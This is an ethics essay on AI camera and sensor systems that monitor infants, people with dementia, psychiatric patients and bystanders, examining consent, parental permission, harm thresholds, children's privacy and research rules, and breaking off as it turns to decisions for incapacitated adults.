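# AI systems that observe people who cannot consent: infants, people with dementia and bystanders

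## Who is watched, by what systems, and why consent fails

Cameras and microphones linked to machine-learning software now monitor people who have not consented. Some cannot consent, including infants in cots, people with advanced dementia in care homes, and patients in the worst days of a mental illness. Others, such as a stranger who walks past someone wearing smart glasses, could consent, but nobody asks them. Privacy rules are mostly written for an adult who reads a notice and accepts or declines. In these cases there is usually no such adult, or the adult is not the person being recorded. Someone therefore has to settle who may decide for that person and what the software may be used to infer about them from the recording.

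The baby monitor is the most familiar example. In The New York Times' *Welcome to the Age of Smart Baby Monitors* (2026), a parent describes a Nanit camera that has pointed straight down at their daughter's body on all but a few nights of her life. It sends high-definition footage to a server, where algorithms log her movements and when her eyes open and close. An app gives the parents a "sleep efficiency" score from zero to 100, and shows how long she took to fall asleep and how many times she needed them. Nanit also advertises that the same camera can monitor breathing with no sensor on the child and, in *A personalized sleep coach in your pocket*, promises a single sleep score every morning. The parents had only wanted to check on her from their phones. The writer admits to loving the other features while knowing they were unnecessary for a child who slept fairly well.

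The observed person is the one in the recording, who is usually not the user. Here, that is the daughter. Her parents are the users, who receive the results, and Nanit is the provider, which makes and runs the device.

### Systems in use in 2026

The baby monitor company Nanit reports more than $100 million in revenue and at least a million daily users, according to *How baby monitors became another battleground over kids and tech* (Hinchliffe, 2026). Its competitors include CuboAi, whose camera alerts parents to coughing or a covered face, and Owlet, whose sock measures pulse and blood oxygen (The Hustle, *Even babies are living in an AI-powered surveillance state*). Owlet advertises the sock as the first over-the-counter infant monitor cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. In September 2025, the agency urged caution about vital-sign monitors it had not reviewed. Nanit plans to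 use $50 million in new funding to track speech and motor skills and to keep its camera in children's bedrooms into early adolescence, according to a Times report quoted in *Spyware for Babies* (Schneier, 2026).

In hospitals, AI systems observe babies mainly in research. *Camera-based respiratory rate monitoring in unmodified neonatal intensive care*, for instance, uses 434.6 hours of video of 20 babies in a UK unit. Adults are usually monitored to prevent falls. *Attitudes Towards Remote Monitoring for Falls Prevention* (Stephen, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 35 studies, 27 from hospitals and eight from residential aged care. In the most common hospital arrangement, a technician in another room watches six to 15 patients at once. Care homes more often have a screen that nurses glance at between other tasks. About a fifth of the studies, all small pilots, covered systems in which software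 raises the alarm.

*Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Video Monitoring for Inpatient Fall Prevention* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a larger and more recent study from South Korea, compared 3,002 admissions to a cancer ward with AI cameras against 3,002 matched earlier admissions without them. There were 17 falls with the cameras and 20 without, a difference far too small to be statistically significant.

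Oxevision, which its maker renamed LIO in August 2025, monitors patients in English mental health wards. An infrared camera in the patient's bedroom measures vital signs and alerts staff to risky activity. Williamson (2026) reports in *‘Creepy’ Bedroom Surveillance Tech a ‘Clear Legal Risk’ for NHS Trusts* that about 40% of NHS trusts use it.

Smart glasses have a camera on the wearer's face, so they record whoever the wearer looks at. *Apple’s Flirtation With Surveillance Tech Could Put Its Reputation to the Test* (Barr, 2026) relays a report that Apple, which already offers AI summaries of security video, is developing small home sensors that capture a room at very low resolution and use AI to interpret the scene.

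A user can also give a general-purpose model a clip from any of these devices and ask whether a baby's breathing looks normal, whether a father's walk is getting worse, or who a man in the clip is. The maker of a baby monitor decides in advance what its software will report, but with a general-purpose model the user decides when asking the question, possibly years after the recording and about someone who only passed through the shot.

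### Five steps from recording to action

Monitoring is easier to judge as five activities than as one: capturing, detecting an event, inferring something from it, disclosing the result, and acting on it. An inference here means a conclusion that goes beyond what the recording plainly shows. Philips's privacy notice for a cot camera (2026) and the Korean ward both illustrate the sequence.

| Step | Cot camera (Philips) | Hospital room (Lee and colleagues) |
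|---|---|---|
| Capturing | Video and sound stream to the parents' app | A ceiling camera films a shared room day and night |
| Detecting | Software inside the camera unit picks out a cry | Software picks out a posture, such as lying on the floor or bending at the waist |
| Inferring | A second company, Zoundream, labels the cry: hungry, sleepy, uncomfortable, irritated or needing to burp | Software classifies the movement as a fall or not |
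| Disclosing | The label appears in the app and stays there for up to 30 days | Blurred video of the room enlarges on a screen at the nurses' station |
| Acting | A parent feeds the child, or waits | A nurse checks the picture and, if necessary, goes to the bedside |

Philips separates its permissions along roughly these lines, and all of them come from the parent. Its contract with the parent covers streaming. Sleep and breathing analysis needs the parent's explicit consent, because Philips regards those inferences as potentially sensitive. Cry labelling requires a separate account with Zoundream, and using diagnostic data to improve the product requires further consent. A parent can therefore stream video without agreeing to the analysis.

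O'Neill (2001) argues in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* that permission for one step does not cover the next, because a person consents to something under a particular description. Consent is a propositional attitude, like belief or hope. Such attitudes are "referentially opaque", which means that replacing one true description of a thing with another can make a true statement false. A father can agree to a device that tells him when his son cries without agreeing to a device that sends fragments of the crying to another company, even if both descriptions are true of the same device. Consent to an act also does not extend to its consequences. If he agrees to the recording, and the recording makes it possible to estimate the boy's risk of a developmental disorder, he has still not agreed to the estimate.

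This argument may set a standard that no consent could meet, since every description leaves out some of what happens. O'Neill accepts this point in the later *Some limits of informed consent*, calling wholly specific consent "an illusion" and arguing that the purpose of asking is to limit deception and coercion. That suggests asking whether someone who agreed to an earlier step would feel deceived by a later one, which is more practical than requiring a signature for each step. A patient who accepts fall detection expects a nurse to come, but may not expect the camera to reveal drug use. Yet Stephen and colleagues found that staff watching for falls also noticed drug use, self-harm, seizures and attempts to leave, and that researchers frequently counted these observations as a bonus.

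Developers can also find new things to infer from a recording after it is made. *Ethical issues in using ambient intelligence in health-care settings* (Martinez-Martin, Luo and colleagues, 2020) notes that they can label old images for new behaviours, and that the people in them may not know what health predictions the data allow. Parents seem to care which predictions are made. In the focus groups behind *Parents’ Perspectives on the Use and Development of Predictive AI in Neonatology*, parents with experience of neonatal intensive care welcomed the idea of short-term predictions but had reservations about longer-term ones. The systems were hypothetical, so this is evidence only of attitudes.

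Acting on a system's output raises a separate problem. Martinez-Martin and colleagues ask whether an output should trigger a decision automatically or go to a person who decides, and whether it is better to alert too often or too rarely. A daughter who agrees to a camera in her mother's room has not thereby agreed to staff putting up a bed rail whenever the software reports restlessness.

### What valid consent requires

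Informed consent became the dominant doctrine in medicine during the 20th century, displacing an older trust that the doctor knows best, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*. Philosophers divide it into components in various ways. The same article includes a list by the bioethicists Beauchamp and Childress, who name seven, from competence and voluntariness through disclosure and understanding to a decision and an authorisation. For recordings, five conditions matter most.

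*Understanding, Communication, and Consent* argues that to consent, even a capable and willing person has to understand what she is authorising. Hospitals often don't give people the information they need for this. In a survey of 52 patients and relatives cited by Stephen and colleagues, 33% reported that nobody had explained the video monitoring, and 44% had heard nothing about how the hospital protected their privacy.

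**Capacity** is the ability to understand, retain and weigh the information for a particular decision, and to communicate a choice. It can vary between decisions and over time, so a diagnosis does not determine whether someone has it. Someone with moderate dementia may understand what a camera in her bedroom would mean, and refuse it, but be unable to follow how software turns her gait into a risk score. She then has capacity for the first of the five steps but not the third.

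Consent is voluntary only if the person is free to refuse. Patients on the Korean ward signed during admission, when refusing the camera may feel like refusing admission itself. Defaults matter too. Stephen and colleagues describe a hospital that asked for consent and rarely got it, with patients citing privacy. Far fewer patients refused in hospitals that treated the camera as standard care and left patients to object. The hospitals and their patients differed, but it would be rash to read the low refusal rates as agreement.

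**A specific purpose.** This follows from O'Neill's argument: "for safety" describes almost anything a camera might do, and so permits nothing in particular.

Participants in a neonatal study in Cambridge, *Continuous non-contact vital sign monitoring of neonates in intensive care units*, had the right to leave at any time and have their data deleted, though in practice their parents would have to exercise it. Consumer terms can be weaker. If a parent withdraws consent to app analytics, Philips stops collecting more data but may keep using what it already has.

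### Four ways consent fails

An infant has never had the capacity to consent, so there is no earlier opinion to consult, and a baby who cries under a camera is not objecting to the camera. That leaves the wishes of the person the infant will become, who will inherit the recordings and scores. Some companies also appeal to that person. The Hustle mentions the argument that monitored children may eventually be interested in their own sleep data, and some probably will be. But keeping the data leaves the choice to the grown child only if nobody has copied or used it in the meantime. Nanit's plans for early adolescence add a harder case, because during those years the child develops opinions about a camera in the bedroom and, later, the capacity to decide. Permission that a parent gave at birth does not settle the matter if a twelve-year-old wants the camera removed.

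Dementia takes away the capacity to consent, usually gradually. In a Danish feasibility study, one of 35 studies that Stephen and colleagues reviewed, relatives had to consent for 39 of 44 participants, who were chosen for restlessness and confusion, whatever the cause. Unlike infants, people with dementia have past habits and sometimes explicit views that can indicate what they would want. For example, a man who always locked his bathroom door has left some evidence of how he would feel about cameras. A resident may also have agreed to a camera early in the illness and since forgotten what it is for. Their consent remains on file, but they can no longer withdraw it because they do not know what they agreed to. One care-home study recommended "individual continuous assessment" of consent for such residents but did not explain how staff would do this.

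In a mental health crisis, the capacity to consent can come and go. A patient may be unable to weigh the case for a bedroom camera on Monday but able to by Thursday, and many patients on mental health wards have capacity throughout. England's care regulator, the Care Quality Commission (CQC), tells its inspectors in *Digital contactless patient monitoring technologies in mental health in-patient services* (2025) to look for consent or a best interests assessment, which is a judgement of what is best for the patient overall. For patients detained by law, inspectors check whether staff considered the patient's views.

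Hospitals differ over what to do before a patient's capacity is established. An undated NHS flowchart, *Ward consent process*, tells staff to switch the system on at admission, inform the responsible clinician of any objection within 24 hours, and hold a meeting to establish capacity within 72 hours. The camera therefore runs while capacity is most in doubt. *Vision based patient monitoring system (VBPMS) policy*, from the NHS trust RDaSH, instead requires explicit consent before activation and rules out blanket use.

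Patients can still express what they want in those days. *Do remote monitoring systems compromise patients' rights?* reports patients choosing to sleep in the bathroom or the corridor instead of their bedrooms. Ethicists call this dissent, meaning refusal, in words or behaviour, by someone who may be unable to refuse in a legally valid way. A fear of surveillance can be a symptom, and it can also be a reasonable response to a camera in the bedroom, but either way it keeps these patients out of their beds. The main objection in Stop Oxevision's *Open letter on the use of Oxevision in inpatient settings* is to round-the-clock monitoring without ongoing consent, which matters most where capacity fluctuates.

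Bystanders have the capacity to consent, but nobody asks them. On wards they include the patient in the next bed, who needs no monitoring but lies within the camera's view. In *Ambient Intelligence as a Public Good in Healthcare*, Luenprakansit and Schulman concede that hospital sensing captures patients, families and staff with no opportunity to opt out. They propose treating it in shared spaces like a public health programme, with formal review and a duty to show that the benefits justify the burdens. This is a credible approach for a hospital, which has committees and can post a sign, but it does little for someone on a train sitting opposite a wearer of smart glasses. Of the four cases, this is the only one in which the observed person could refuse on the spot if asked.

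### Observed person, user and provider

Someone who uses a sleep app on their own phone is also the person it observes, so consent is at least possible. When a system observes someone other than its user, the user can agree to monitoring that benefits them but harms the person observed.

Providers and users can also want different things. BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Finds Certain Smart Baby Monitor Challenged Messages Not Conveyed* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the US advertising industry's self-regulator recommended that Nanit drop or qualify the claim "Nanit alerts me if anything is wrong", along with any suggestion that its monitor prevents sudden infant death. Nanit had already withdrawn claims that the monitor tracks heart rate and had saved a baby's life. The complaint came from Owlet, which sells a competing sock monitor. Nanit disputed parts of the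 decision but agreed to comply. Broad promises sell monitors, but parents need to know what the camera will miss, because the infant bears the risk if they do not.

In institutions, the system has several users with different concerns. Stephen and colleagues found that executives valued efficient use of staff, while families worried that cameras would replace human contact. Families also assumed that someone was watching the feed continuously, which was not always true. Yet families minded bedroom cameras less than staff did, particularly when the resident had dementia, so a relative's consent may be a poor guide to how much the resident would mind. There is little evidence of residents' own views to compare it with, since 86% of the studies concentrated on staff. The only study devoted entirely to patients was a conference abstract in which a clinician-researcher interpreted their experience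 on their behalf.

Legislators have so far found it easier to guard against outsiders. The baby monitor law that New York's governor signed in October 2026 targets hackers. Its bill, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), requires internet-connected monitors to have security features and a warning label, with a penalty of up to $250 for a first violation. It does not limit what a provider may infer about the child, and it exempts multi-functional devices, so it does not cover an ordinary security camera pointed at a cot.

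## What parents may permit on behalf of a child

New York's baby monitor law leaves parents to decide what a provider may infer about their child. Paediatric ethicists have debated for decades how far such decisions belong to parents, mostly in relation to surgery, drugs and vaccines. Much of that debate also applies to cameras. One important difference is that parents in a hospital need the agreement of a doctor who has separate duties to the child, whereas they can buy a camera online without anyone in that role reviewing the decision.

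### Permission instead of consent

Doctors have often treated a parent's signature as consent by proxy. The American Academy of Pediatrics objects to that phrase in *Informed Consent, Parental Permission, and Assent in Pediatric Practice* (1995), because someone who consents draws on her own beliefs, values and goals, and no one else can do that for her. A paediatrician must also treat a child according to what he needs, whatever his parents say. The Academy therefore keeps the word "consent" for patients who have the capacity and the legal power to decide, and says that parents give informed permission.

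Parental permission requires as much information and understanding as consent does, but it carries less authority. Doctors must ordinarily accept a competent adult's refusal of life-saving treatment, but if parents refuse it for their child, doctors can ask a court to authorize it.

Parents also differ from a daughter who decides for a mother with dementia. They have no earlier wishes to follow and, as Salter (2026) points out in *Between Patient, Parent and Provider*, children don't usually choose who decides for them. Parents decide by default, and they generally know the child well, want what is good for him and are responsible for their decisions.

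Asking parents for permission has uses beyond legal protection. *Reasons to Amplify the Role of Parental Permission in Pediatric Treatment* suggests that it can bring out relevant facts and values, and encourage parents to resist poor default practices. A mother who has to open a separate account before the Philips camera will label her baby's cries at least has a chance to consider whether she wants the labels.

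### Best interests and the harm threshold

Parents can choose badly for a child without giving anyone grounds to intervene. Salter distinguishes guidance principles, which cover how parents ought to choose, from intervention principles, which cover when somebody else may overrule them.

The best interests standard has often served both purposes. It requires the decision-maker to choose the option that does the child the most good overall. Diekema (2004), in *Parental Refusals of Medical Treatment*, argues that it is the wrong test for overruling parents. People disagree about what is best for a child, often because their values differ. Parents who are Jehovah's Witnesses, for example, may believe that a blood transfusion will deprive their daughter of salvation. In ordinary life, nobody holds parents to this standard either. Diekema gives the example of driving to Starbucks for a coffee with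 the children in the car, which exposes them to a small risk without benefiting them.

Diekema instead proposes a harm threshold, under which the state may intervene only if the parents' decision puts the child at significant risk of serious harm compared with the other options. The harm must also be imminent, and the treatment the parents refuse must be necessary, proven and clearly better for the child than their own plan. If a less intrusive option would prevent the harm, the state should use it. Officials would also have to act the same way in all similar cases, and most parents would have to find the intervention reasonable.

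The case of Colin Newmark, a boy in Delaware with Burkitt's lymphoma, shows how the conditions work together. His parents, who were Christian Scientists, refused chemotherapy that gave him a less than 40% chance of survival. Their refusal raised his risk of death from about 60% to 100%, a serious harm. The Delaware Supreme Court still let the refusal stand because the treatment was dangerous and would probably fail.

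In a harder case from Salter, nine-year-old Jaylen has Crohn's disease. His doctor recommends a drug, infliximab, but his parents prefer an elimination diet with no published evidence behind it. The diet risks stunting his growth and putting him in hospital, though he is in no immediate danger. If best interests is the test for intervention, the doctor has good grounds for going to court. Under Diekema's conditions, however, the doctor should probably keep talking to the parents, at least until the danger is more immediate.

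English courts decide disputes over a child's medical treatment according to the child's best interests. They don't need evidence of significant harm, as they do before taking a child into care. Some parents and academics called for a harm threshold in treatment disputes after the cases of Charlie Gard and Alfie Evans, two seriously ill children whose parents fought the withdrawal of life support, as Neefjes (2023) recounts in *The Effects of Introducing a Harm Threshold for Medical Treatment Decisions*.

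Archard, Cave and Brierley (2023), in *How should we decide how to treat the child*, defend the existing law. They observe that a harm threshold favours parents only if one already presumes that parents should prevail when neither option is seriously harmful. The same threshold would favour doctors if the presumption were in their favour. John Stuart Mill's defence of liberty, which Diekema draws on, cannot justify the presumption for parents, because it protects choices about one's own life and a child is a separate person. The usual alternative argument is that parents know their child best. Archard and colleagues answer that knowing a child's moods and fears is different from knowing what is good for her. A camera does little to help parents judge what is good for her. Parents who see a sleep score of 71 have learned something about their daughter, but they may not know whether 71 is a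 problem.

Diekema concedes that "serious" and "significant" need interpretation. Birchley (2015), in *Harm is all you need?*, thinks this concession defeats the proposal and cites four English cases in support. In each, a childless couple had sought fertility treatment in Africa and come home with a baby they wrongly believed was genetically theirs. The couples' care of the babies was thought to be exemplary. Judges applying the statutory harm threshold reached different conclusions, and at least one child was permanently removed while others reportedly stayed. Birchley adds that English judges tend to avoid the word "harm" when they overrule well-meaning parents because it implies blame.

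Diekema replies that every test leaves room for judgement, and that the harm threshold at least directs that judgement to the right question. This seems correct for baby monitors, since it would be absurd for a court to decide whether a family had bought the best one. But the harm threshold would allow almost any monitor on sale, so it doesn't help parents choose one or help a provider decide what to build.

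### Basic needs and family interests

The physician and ethicist Lainie Friedman Ross has proposed a model called constrained parental autonomy, which lets parents trade one child's best interests against the family's interests, provided they secure every child's basic needs. This condition rules out abuse, neglect and exploitation, and requires parents to give each child the skills, liberties and opportunities needed to become an adult who can form and pursue a life plan. In *Pediatric Decision Making*, Quist (2019) sides with Ross and quotes her view that outsiders should leave "good enough" decisions alone.

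Ross's model suits much home monitoring better than the best interests standard does. Suppose a camera lets two exhausted parents sleep but does nothing for their healthy baby. Under a literal best interests standard, they would have to pretend the camera was for him, whereas Ross's model lets them give their own sleep as a reason for using it. The model's ban on exploitation also provides some grounds for objecting to providers' offers. If the parents accept a cheaper subscription in return for letting the provider keep and use the footage, they are trading the baby's privacy for money, and whether that is exploitation depends partly on how much privacy they trade.

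Quist notes that people may disagree about how to balance a child's rights against a family's, just as they disagree about what is best. A standard built around becoming an autonomous adult also gives little guidance for a child whose intellectual disability makes that unlikely.

There is also a wide range between a child's basic needs and what is best for her. In a 2026 exchange about vaccination, *Best Interest, Basic Interest, and Parental Autonomy in Child Vaccination Choices* describes basic interests such as clean water, protection from lethal disease and some education, but doubts that everything else should depend on what parents happen to value. Nearly everyone can agree that some things are good for children even if they aren't basic. Pierik and Verweij accept this in *Reconsidering Inducing Immunity?*, but they deny that parents have a strict obligation to do what is best and describe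 the parents' role as one of care and responsibility. Privacy in infancy may fall within this range. A baby can thrive while a company stores video of her in her cot, but most people would probably think it better if the company did not.

The rival camps have since agreed on some points. In 2022, 17 scholars including Diekema, Ross and Loretta Kopelman, a defender of best interests, met in St Louis and worked towards six recommendations, which Rotermund lists in *SLU Ethicists, Leading Scholars Publish Guidance for Parents, Physicians Making Medical Decisions*. Parents have wide but limited discretion, and should promote the child's health while balancing other obligations. Doctors should seek state intervention if gentler measures have failed and the parents' decision either risks serious, imminent harm or fails to meet the child's basic interests. The group left open whether this applies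 to newborns, and a later essay, *Pediatric Decision-Making*, concluded that it does. Four of the six recommendations assign tasks to clinicians, such as advising on the best evidence or including the child, but a family using a consumer camera has no clinician to carry them out.

### The right to an open future

A recording of an infant may matter more to that person at 25 than at six months. In 1980 the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a right to an open future, which protects choices they will be able to make only as adults. An infant cannot yet exercise a right to walk down the street, but someone who cut off his legs would violate that right in advance. Feinberg called such claims "rights-in-trust", and they limit what parents may do while the child is young.

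Millum (2014), in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*, finds the argument much weaker than its popularity suggests. Cutting off a baby's legs is an assault, so the example would shock us even if the baby were never going to walk. It also destroys a capacity, whereas most disputes about upbringing concern particular options. Millum adds that respecting someone's autonomy means respecting what they decide now. If Amitabh agrees today to lend Bailu a pen, it doesn't matter that he refused yesterday and would refuse tomorrow. An infant can't make such decisions yet, and the autonomy he will have later doesn't create a duty to respect it now. The pen example is less convincing for recordings, because Amitabh will get his pen back, while a grown child may never recover every copy of a video.

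It is also unclear how open the future has to be. Feinberg sometimes wrote that children should reach adulthood with as many options as possible. But *Children's Rights*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that a child who trains intensively as a musician gives up other careers, and that some options aren't worth keeping. Keeping as many options as possible would also rule out a family photo album, because the grown child might have preferred that no pictures existed. Philosophers who cite Feinberg usually settle for a reasonable range of important options. Millum replies that this version needs some other principle to pick out the important options, and that the idea of an open future then adds nothing to that principle.

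In *No right to an open future*, Millum (2025) concludes that any sound claim made in the name of a right to an open future rests on the child's interests or on some less controversial right. Where cameras are involved, privacy is a good candidate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists it with health and bodily integrity among the interests that welfare rights protect, and on the common view it describes, both adults and children hold such rights. If so, an infant already has a claim to privacy. Relying on that claim also avoids the mistake, which Salter warns against, of valuing the future adult at the expense of the present child. A three-year-old who plays under a camera that scores her speech may lose some privacy at the time, whatever she later thinks about the footage.

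### What researchers may do with parents' permission

American rules on parental permission are most precise for research. *Subpart D — Additional Protections for Children Involved as Subjects in Research*, part of the federal regulations known as 45 CFR 46, covers studies that the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) conducts or funds. An ethics committee, called an institutional review board, sorts each study by its risk and likely benefit to the child. The rules do not bind a company that sells cameras to parents, so the last column of this table is hypothetical.

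| Tier | Main conditions | Parents' permission | A comparable home camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | Risks no greater than those of daily life or routine examinations | One parent can be enough | A live picture that nobody stores |
| More than minimal risk, with a prospect of direct benefit | The benefit justifies the risk and compares well with the alternatives | One parent can be enough | Breathing alerts for a baby with a known breathing problem |
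| Minor increase over minimal risk, with no direct benefit | The experience resembles the child's ordinary situations, and the study should yield vital knowledge about the child's own disorder or condition | Normally both parents | Months of stored video of a sick baby, for a study of the illness |

Studies that fit none of these tiers need approval from the HHS secretary, who must first consult experts and the public. In every tier, researchers must also seek the child's agreement if the child can give it.

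The last tier, set out in eCFR's *Research involving greater than minimal risk and no prospect of direct benefit*, expressly includes monitoring that is unlikely to contribute to the child's wellbeing. Suppose a provider wanted to collect months of video from healthy babies to develop a new product, and a review board judged the risk to be slightly more than minimal. Even if the parents agreed, the board could not approve the study under this tier, because the research must concern the child's disorder or condition, and a healthy baby has none.

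What parents may permit depends largely on whether continuous video is a minimal risk. *Proxy consent to clinical research participation* quotes an international definition that, like the American one, compares a study's risks with those of daily life and routine examinations. Filming does a baby no physical harm, and any risk comes from leaks, wrong labels and later uses. If a million families already accept those risks, a company can argue that they are part of daily life. The industry would then raise the level of risk that counts as minimal by selling more cameras. A better standard would be the risks that are acceptable for children, whether or not they are common. The terms are unclear enough that a federal advisory committee, NHRPAC, devoted a report to them, *Clarifying Specific Portion of 45 CFR 46 Subpart D*.

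A parent could object that a monitor is meant to help her own baby, while research mostly helps other people. That objection is fair for breathing alerts and sleep advice, but not for footage that the provider keeps to improve its products, because the baby bears the risk of that storage for the benefit of the company and its future customers.

### From watching to letting a machine watch

To many parents all this will seem overwrought, since they watch their baby anyway and the camera only helps. Set out in full, their argument runs:

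1. A parent may watch her infant at any hour without asking him.
2. She may hand the watching over to someone else, such as a grandmother or a babysitter.
3. Whatever she may hand over to a person she may hand over to a machine, if the machine collects and reveals no more than that person would.
4. A camera with software collects and reveals no more than an attentive person beside the cot.
5. She may therefore let a camera with software watch.

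Parents have the right to watch an infant at any hour, but that right weakens as the child grows. They may also delegate the watching to a competent substitute, which is one reason exaggerated claims about what a monitor can detect matter so much. The problem with the argument is its fourth premise.

A babysitter may remember that the baby woke at two, but will have forgotten by the end of the month. People who were never in the house can review a recording of the same night years later, using software that did not exist when it was made. The provider keeps the recording on its own servers, may pass parts of it to another company, and may itself be sold. A babysitter can hear a baby crying, but an AI system can also count every breath for eight hours and compare the baby's arm movements with those of thousands of other infants.

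None of these features is enough to rule out a camera. Parents may permit photo albums that last, records held by a clinic, and blood tests that reveal things no parent could see. But a clinic has duties of confidentiality, and a doctor orders a blood test for a reason that concerns the child. The comparison with ordinary watching therefore justifies a live picture, and an alarm that works inside the camera and stores nothing. The Philips camera comes close to this when it detects a cry within the unit. Once the sound goes to a second company for labelling, the parents need a further reason, which should concern their baby.

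### Genetic tests that can wait

Medicine already has guidance on predicting illness in children who did not ask to know. Genetic tests can show whether a healthy child carries the variant for Huntington's disease, which usually appears in adulthood. Johnston (2024) reports in *Rethinking the Rule Against Testing Children for Adult-Onset Conditions* that New Zealand, like many countries, does not test children for such conditions. In the United States, 2013 guidance from the American Academy of Pediatrics and the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics advises deferring these tests unless starting treatment in childhood could reduce illness or death. It allows some exceptions, for instance when uncertainty greatly distresses a family.

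Parents may have understandable reasons to want the result. In an interview with the physician Lantos, the bioethicist Jeremy Garrett mentions shaping a childhood around the result and protecting the child from its consequences. Garrett also recalls how the open-future argument came to dominate the debate in the mid-1990s. Walker (2018) finds that people often invoke a right not to know as well. Johnston points to studies in which people valued choosing whether and when to take a test. But Johnston also notes that the rule has roots in Western philosophy and law, and asks whether it should change.

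The law professor Whelan proposes a stricter approach, according to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. In the *Cruzan* case, the US Supreme Court allowed Missouri to require clear evidence of what an incapacitated woman would have chosen. Whelan argues that parents considering predictive testing should look ahead and ask whether they can know that their child would agree. Parents of an infant can almost never know this, which is a strong reason to wait if the child loses nothing by the delay, but a much weaker reason otherwise.

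A diagnosis predicted from video resembles a genetic result. The parents learn it before the child does and cannot unlearn it, and it may change how they behave toward her. These are reasons to wait, and they are even stronger when the software predicts a condition that nobody can treat until adulthood.

Genetic testing and video prediction also differ in some respects. Someone has to order a genetic test, and a doctor can decline, whereas a provider can add a prediction to a camera through a software update, using video that the parents saved for another purpose. A genetic test also gives the same answer at 18 as at birth, so deferring it preserves the choice, but nobody can film an infancy later. For most conditions, this is a poor reason to record everything and leave the analysis until adulthood, because an adult can be assessed without baby videos and the archive would carry its risks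 for 18 years. The variant for Huntington's predicts the disease with near certainty in many carriers, while predictions from video are usually much less reliable.

Age of onset matters too. *Ethical frameworks of informed consent in the age of pediatric precision medicine* advises people deciding about genetic screening to consider how severe the disease is now, when further symptoms will appear and how well follow-up treatment works. The same considerations make it easier to justify checking a video of a baby for signs of a hearing problem than for a risk of dementia.

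### Assent, Gillick competence and adulthood

Children can take part in decisions long before they can make them alone. The American Academy of Pediatrics describes assent as a process in which a doctor helps the child understand the situation, explains what will happen, checks for undue pressure and asks whether the child is willing. Nobody should ask without meaning to take the answer seriously, and if the treatment will go ahead regardless, the doctor should say so. HHS requires active agreement for assent to research, so a child who merely fails to object has not assented. By the same standard, a toddler who ignores a camera on the shelf has not assented to it.

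A child's refusal can count even when she has no legal power to refuse. The Academy thinks persistent dissent may be binding in research that offers the child no benefit, and gives it considerable weight when an intervention is inessential or can safely wait. Most of what a home camera does for a healthy seven-year-old is inessential and can wait, so if she keeps turning it to face the wall, her parents should normally take it down. The Academy includes a bedwetting alarm for an eight-year-old among its examples of treatment that calls for a child's assent, and such an alarm reveals far less than a camera does.

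A child's view counts for more as the child gets older. *More than one and less than many*, a 2026 review of research on gene and cell therapies, quotes an account in which young children largely follow their parents, older ones decide jointly with them, and adolescents decide mostly for themselves with their parents' support. The Academy cites limited evidence that children from about age 14 may make health decisions as well as adults.

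Since the *Gillick* case of 1985, English law has allowed a child under 16 to consent to medical treatment if she has enough understanding and intelligence to grasp what it involves. A child may be competent to agree to a vaccination but not to a complicated operation. *AI-assisted consent in paediatric medicine* (2025) applies the idea to language models that explain treatments to patients, and proposes letting a competent child decide whether her parents join those conversations.

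*Gillick* concerned medical advice and treatment, so it does not settle who controls a bedroom camera. Its reasoning still applies, because it treats parents' authority as existing for the child's benefit and shrinking as she understands more. A 13-year-old who can explain who sees the video, how long they keep it and what the software infers knows most of what she needs to decide whether to allow the camera. English courts have sometimes overruled minors who refused life-saving treatment, but getting a sleep score is hardly a comparable reason to overrule a child.

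According to OncoLink's *Informed Consent in Pediatric Patients*, participants who turn 18 during a clinical trial must sign their own consent to stay in it. By the same logic, a grown child should be able to find out what recordings a provider still holds, obtain them or have them deleted, and stop any further use. Data protection rules determine how much of this is legally enforceable. In practice, the account is probably in a parent's name, so the provider may have no way to tell the child that the recordings exist.

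### Looking for autism in a healthy infant

Suppose the parents of a healthy four-month-old subscribe to a service that, until she is three, analyses all the video from her cot and playroom for early signs of autism. The provider sends them a risk score each month and keeps the footage. Neither the parents nor their doctor is worried about her development, and nobody in the family is autistic.

If she is autistic, the service might help her get support earlier. But most infants are not autistic, so many alarms could be false even if the software is fairly accurate, and a false alarm may lead her parents to treat ordinary fussiness as a symptom for months. Software can also be biased, a risk that *Accountable Deep-Learning-Based Vision Systems for Preterm Infant Monitoring* (2023) discusses for systems that track babies' movements in intensive care. American paediatricians already recommend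 screening toddlers for autism at 18 and 24 months, which requires no archive. To meet a best interests standard, the service therefore has to do much better than those checks, and her parents have no reason yet to think it will.

Under the harm threshold, parents may still subscribe to the service or refuse it. A worrying score is neither a serious harm nor an imminent one, so the state has no grounds to confiscate the camera. If a high score led parents to try a dangerous "cure", the state could stop them from using it.

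Constrained parental autonomy gives much the same result, because the girl's basic needs are secure and her parents' peace of mind has some value. The parents' choice would be harder to justify under this standard if the score began to limit her opportunities, for example because a nursery asked to see it.

The service does not damage the child's capacities, so only a demanding version of the open-future argument would forbid it outright. She does lose some control over who knows things about her. Her interest in privacy is a reason to analyse the video inside the camera, delete it soon afterwards and keep the score from anyone who does not need it.

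If the service were a study under Subpart D, its designers would probably claim a prospect of direct benefit and would then have to show that the service compared well with ordinary screening. That claim would fail if they only collected data and withheld the scores from parents. They would then have to persuade the review board that the risk was minimal, because a healthy infant with no raised likelihood of autism has no condition to study.

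The rule on genetic testing applies less strongly to this service because autism appears in childhood and support can begin then. If her parents waited until she was 18, she could miss out on early support. The rule would apply fully if the provider later offered to search the same footage for signs of an illness that begins in adulthood. She might be eight by then, and old enough for her parents to ask whether she agrees.

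Under these standards, the parents may subscribe, but a much smaller service would be preferable, in which a clinician interprets a few short clips taken because of a specific worry and the provider then deletes them. The case for subscribing is stronger if the girl has an autistic older brother, because she is then more likely to be autistic herself, a positive result is more likely to be right, and close observation in her first two years has a purpose that concerns her. Her parents would still need a reason for each month of footage that the provider keeps after giving them an answer.

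## Deciding for adults who have lost the capacity to consent

People deciding for an adult with dementia can usually draw on her past views and choices. She may have told her children never to put a camera in her house, or she may have installed several herself. But what she likes and fears today may not fit the views she held at 60.

### Substituted judgement and best interests

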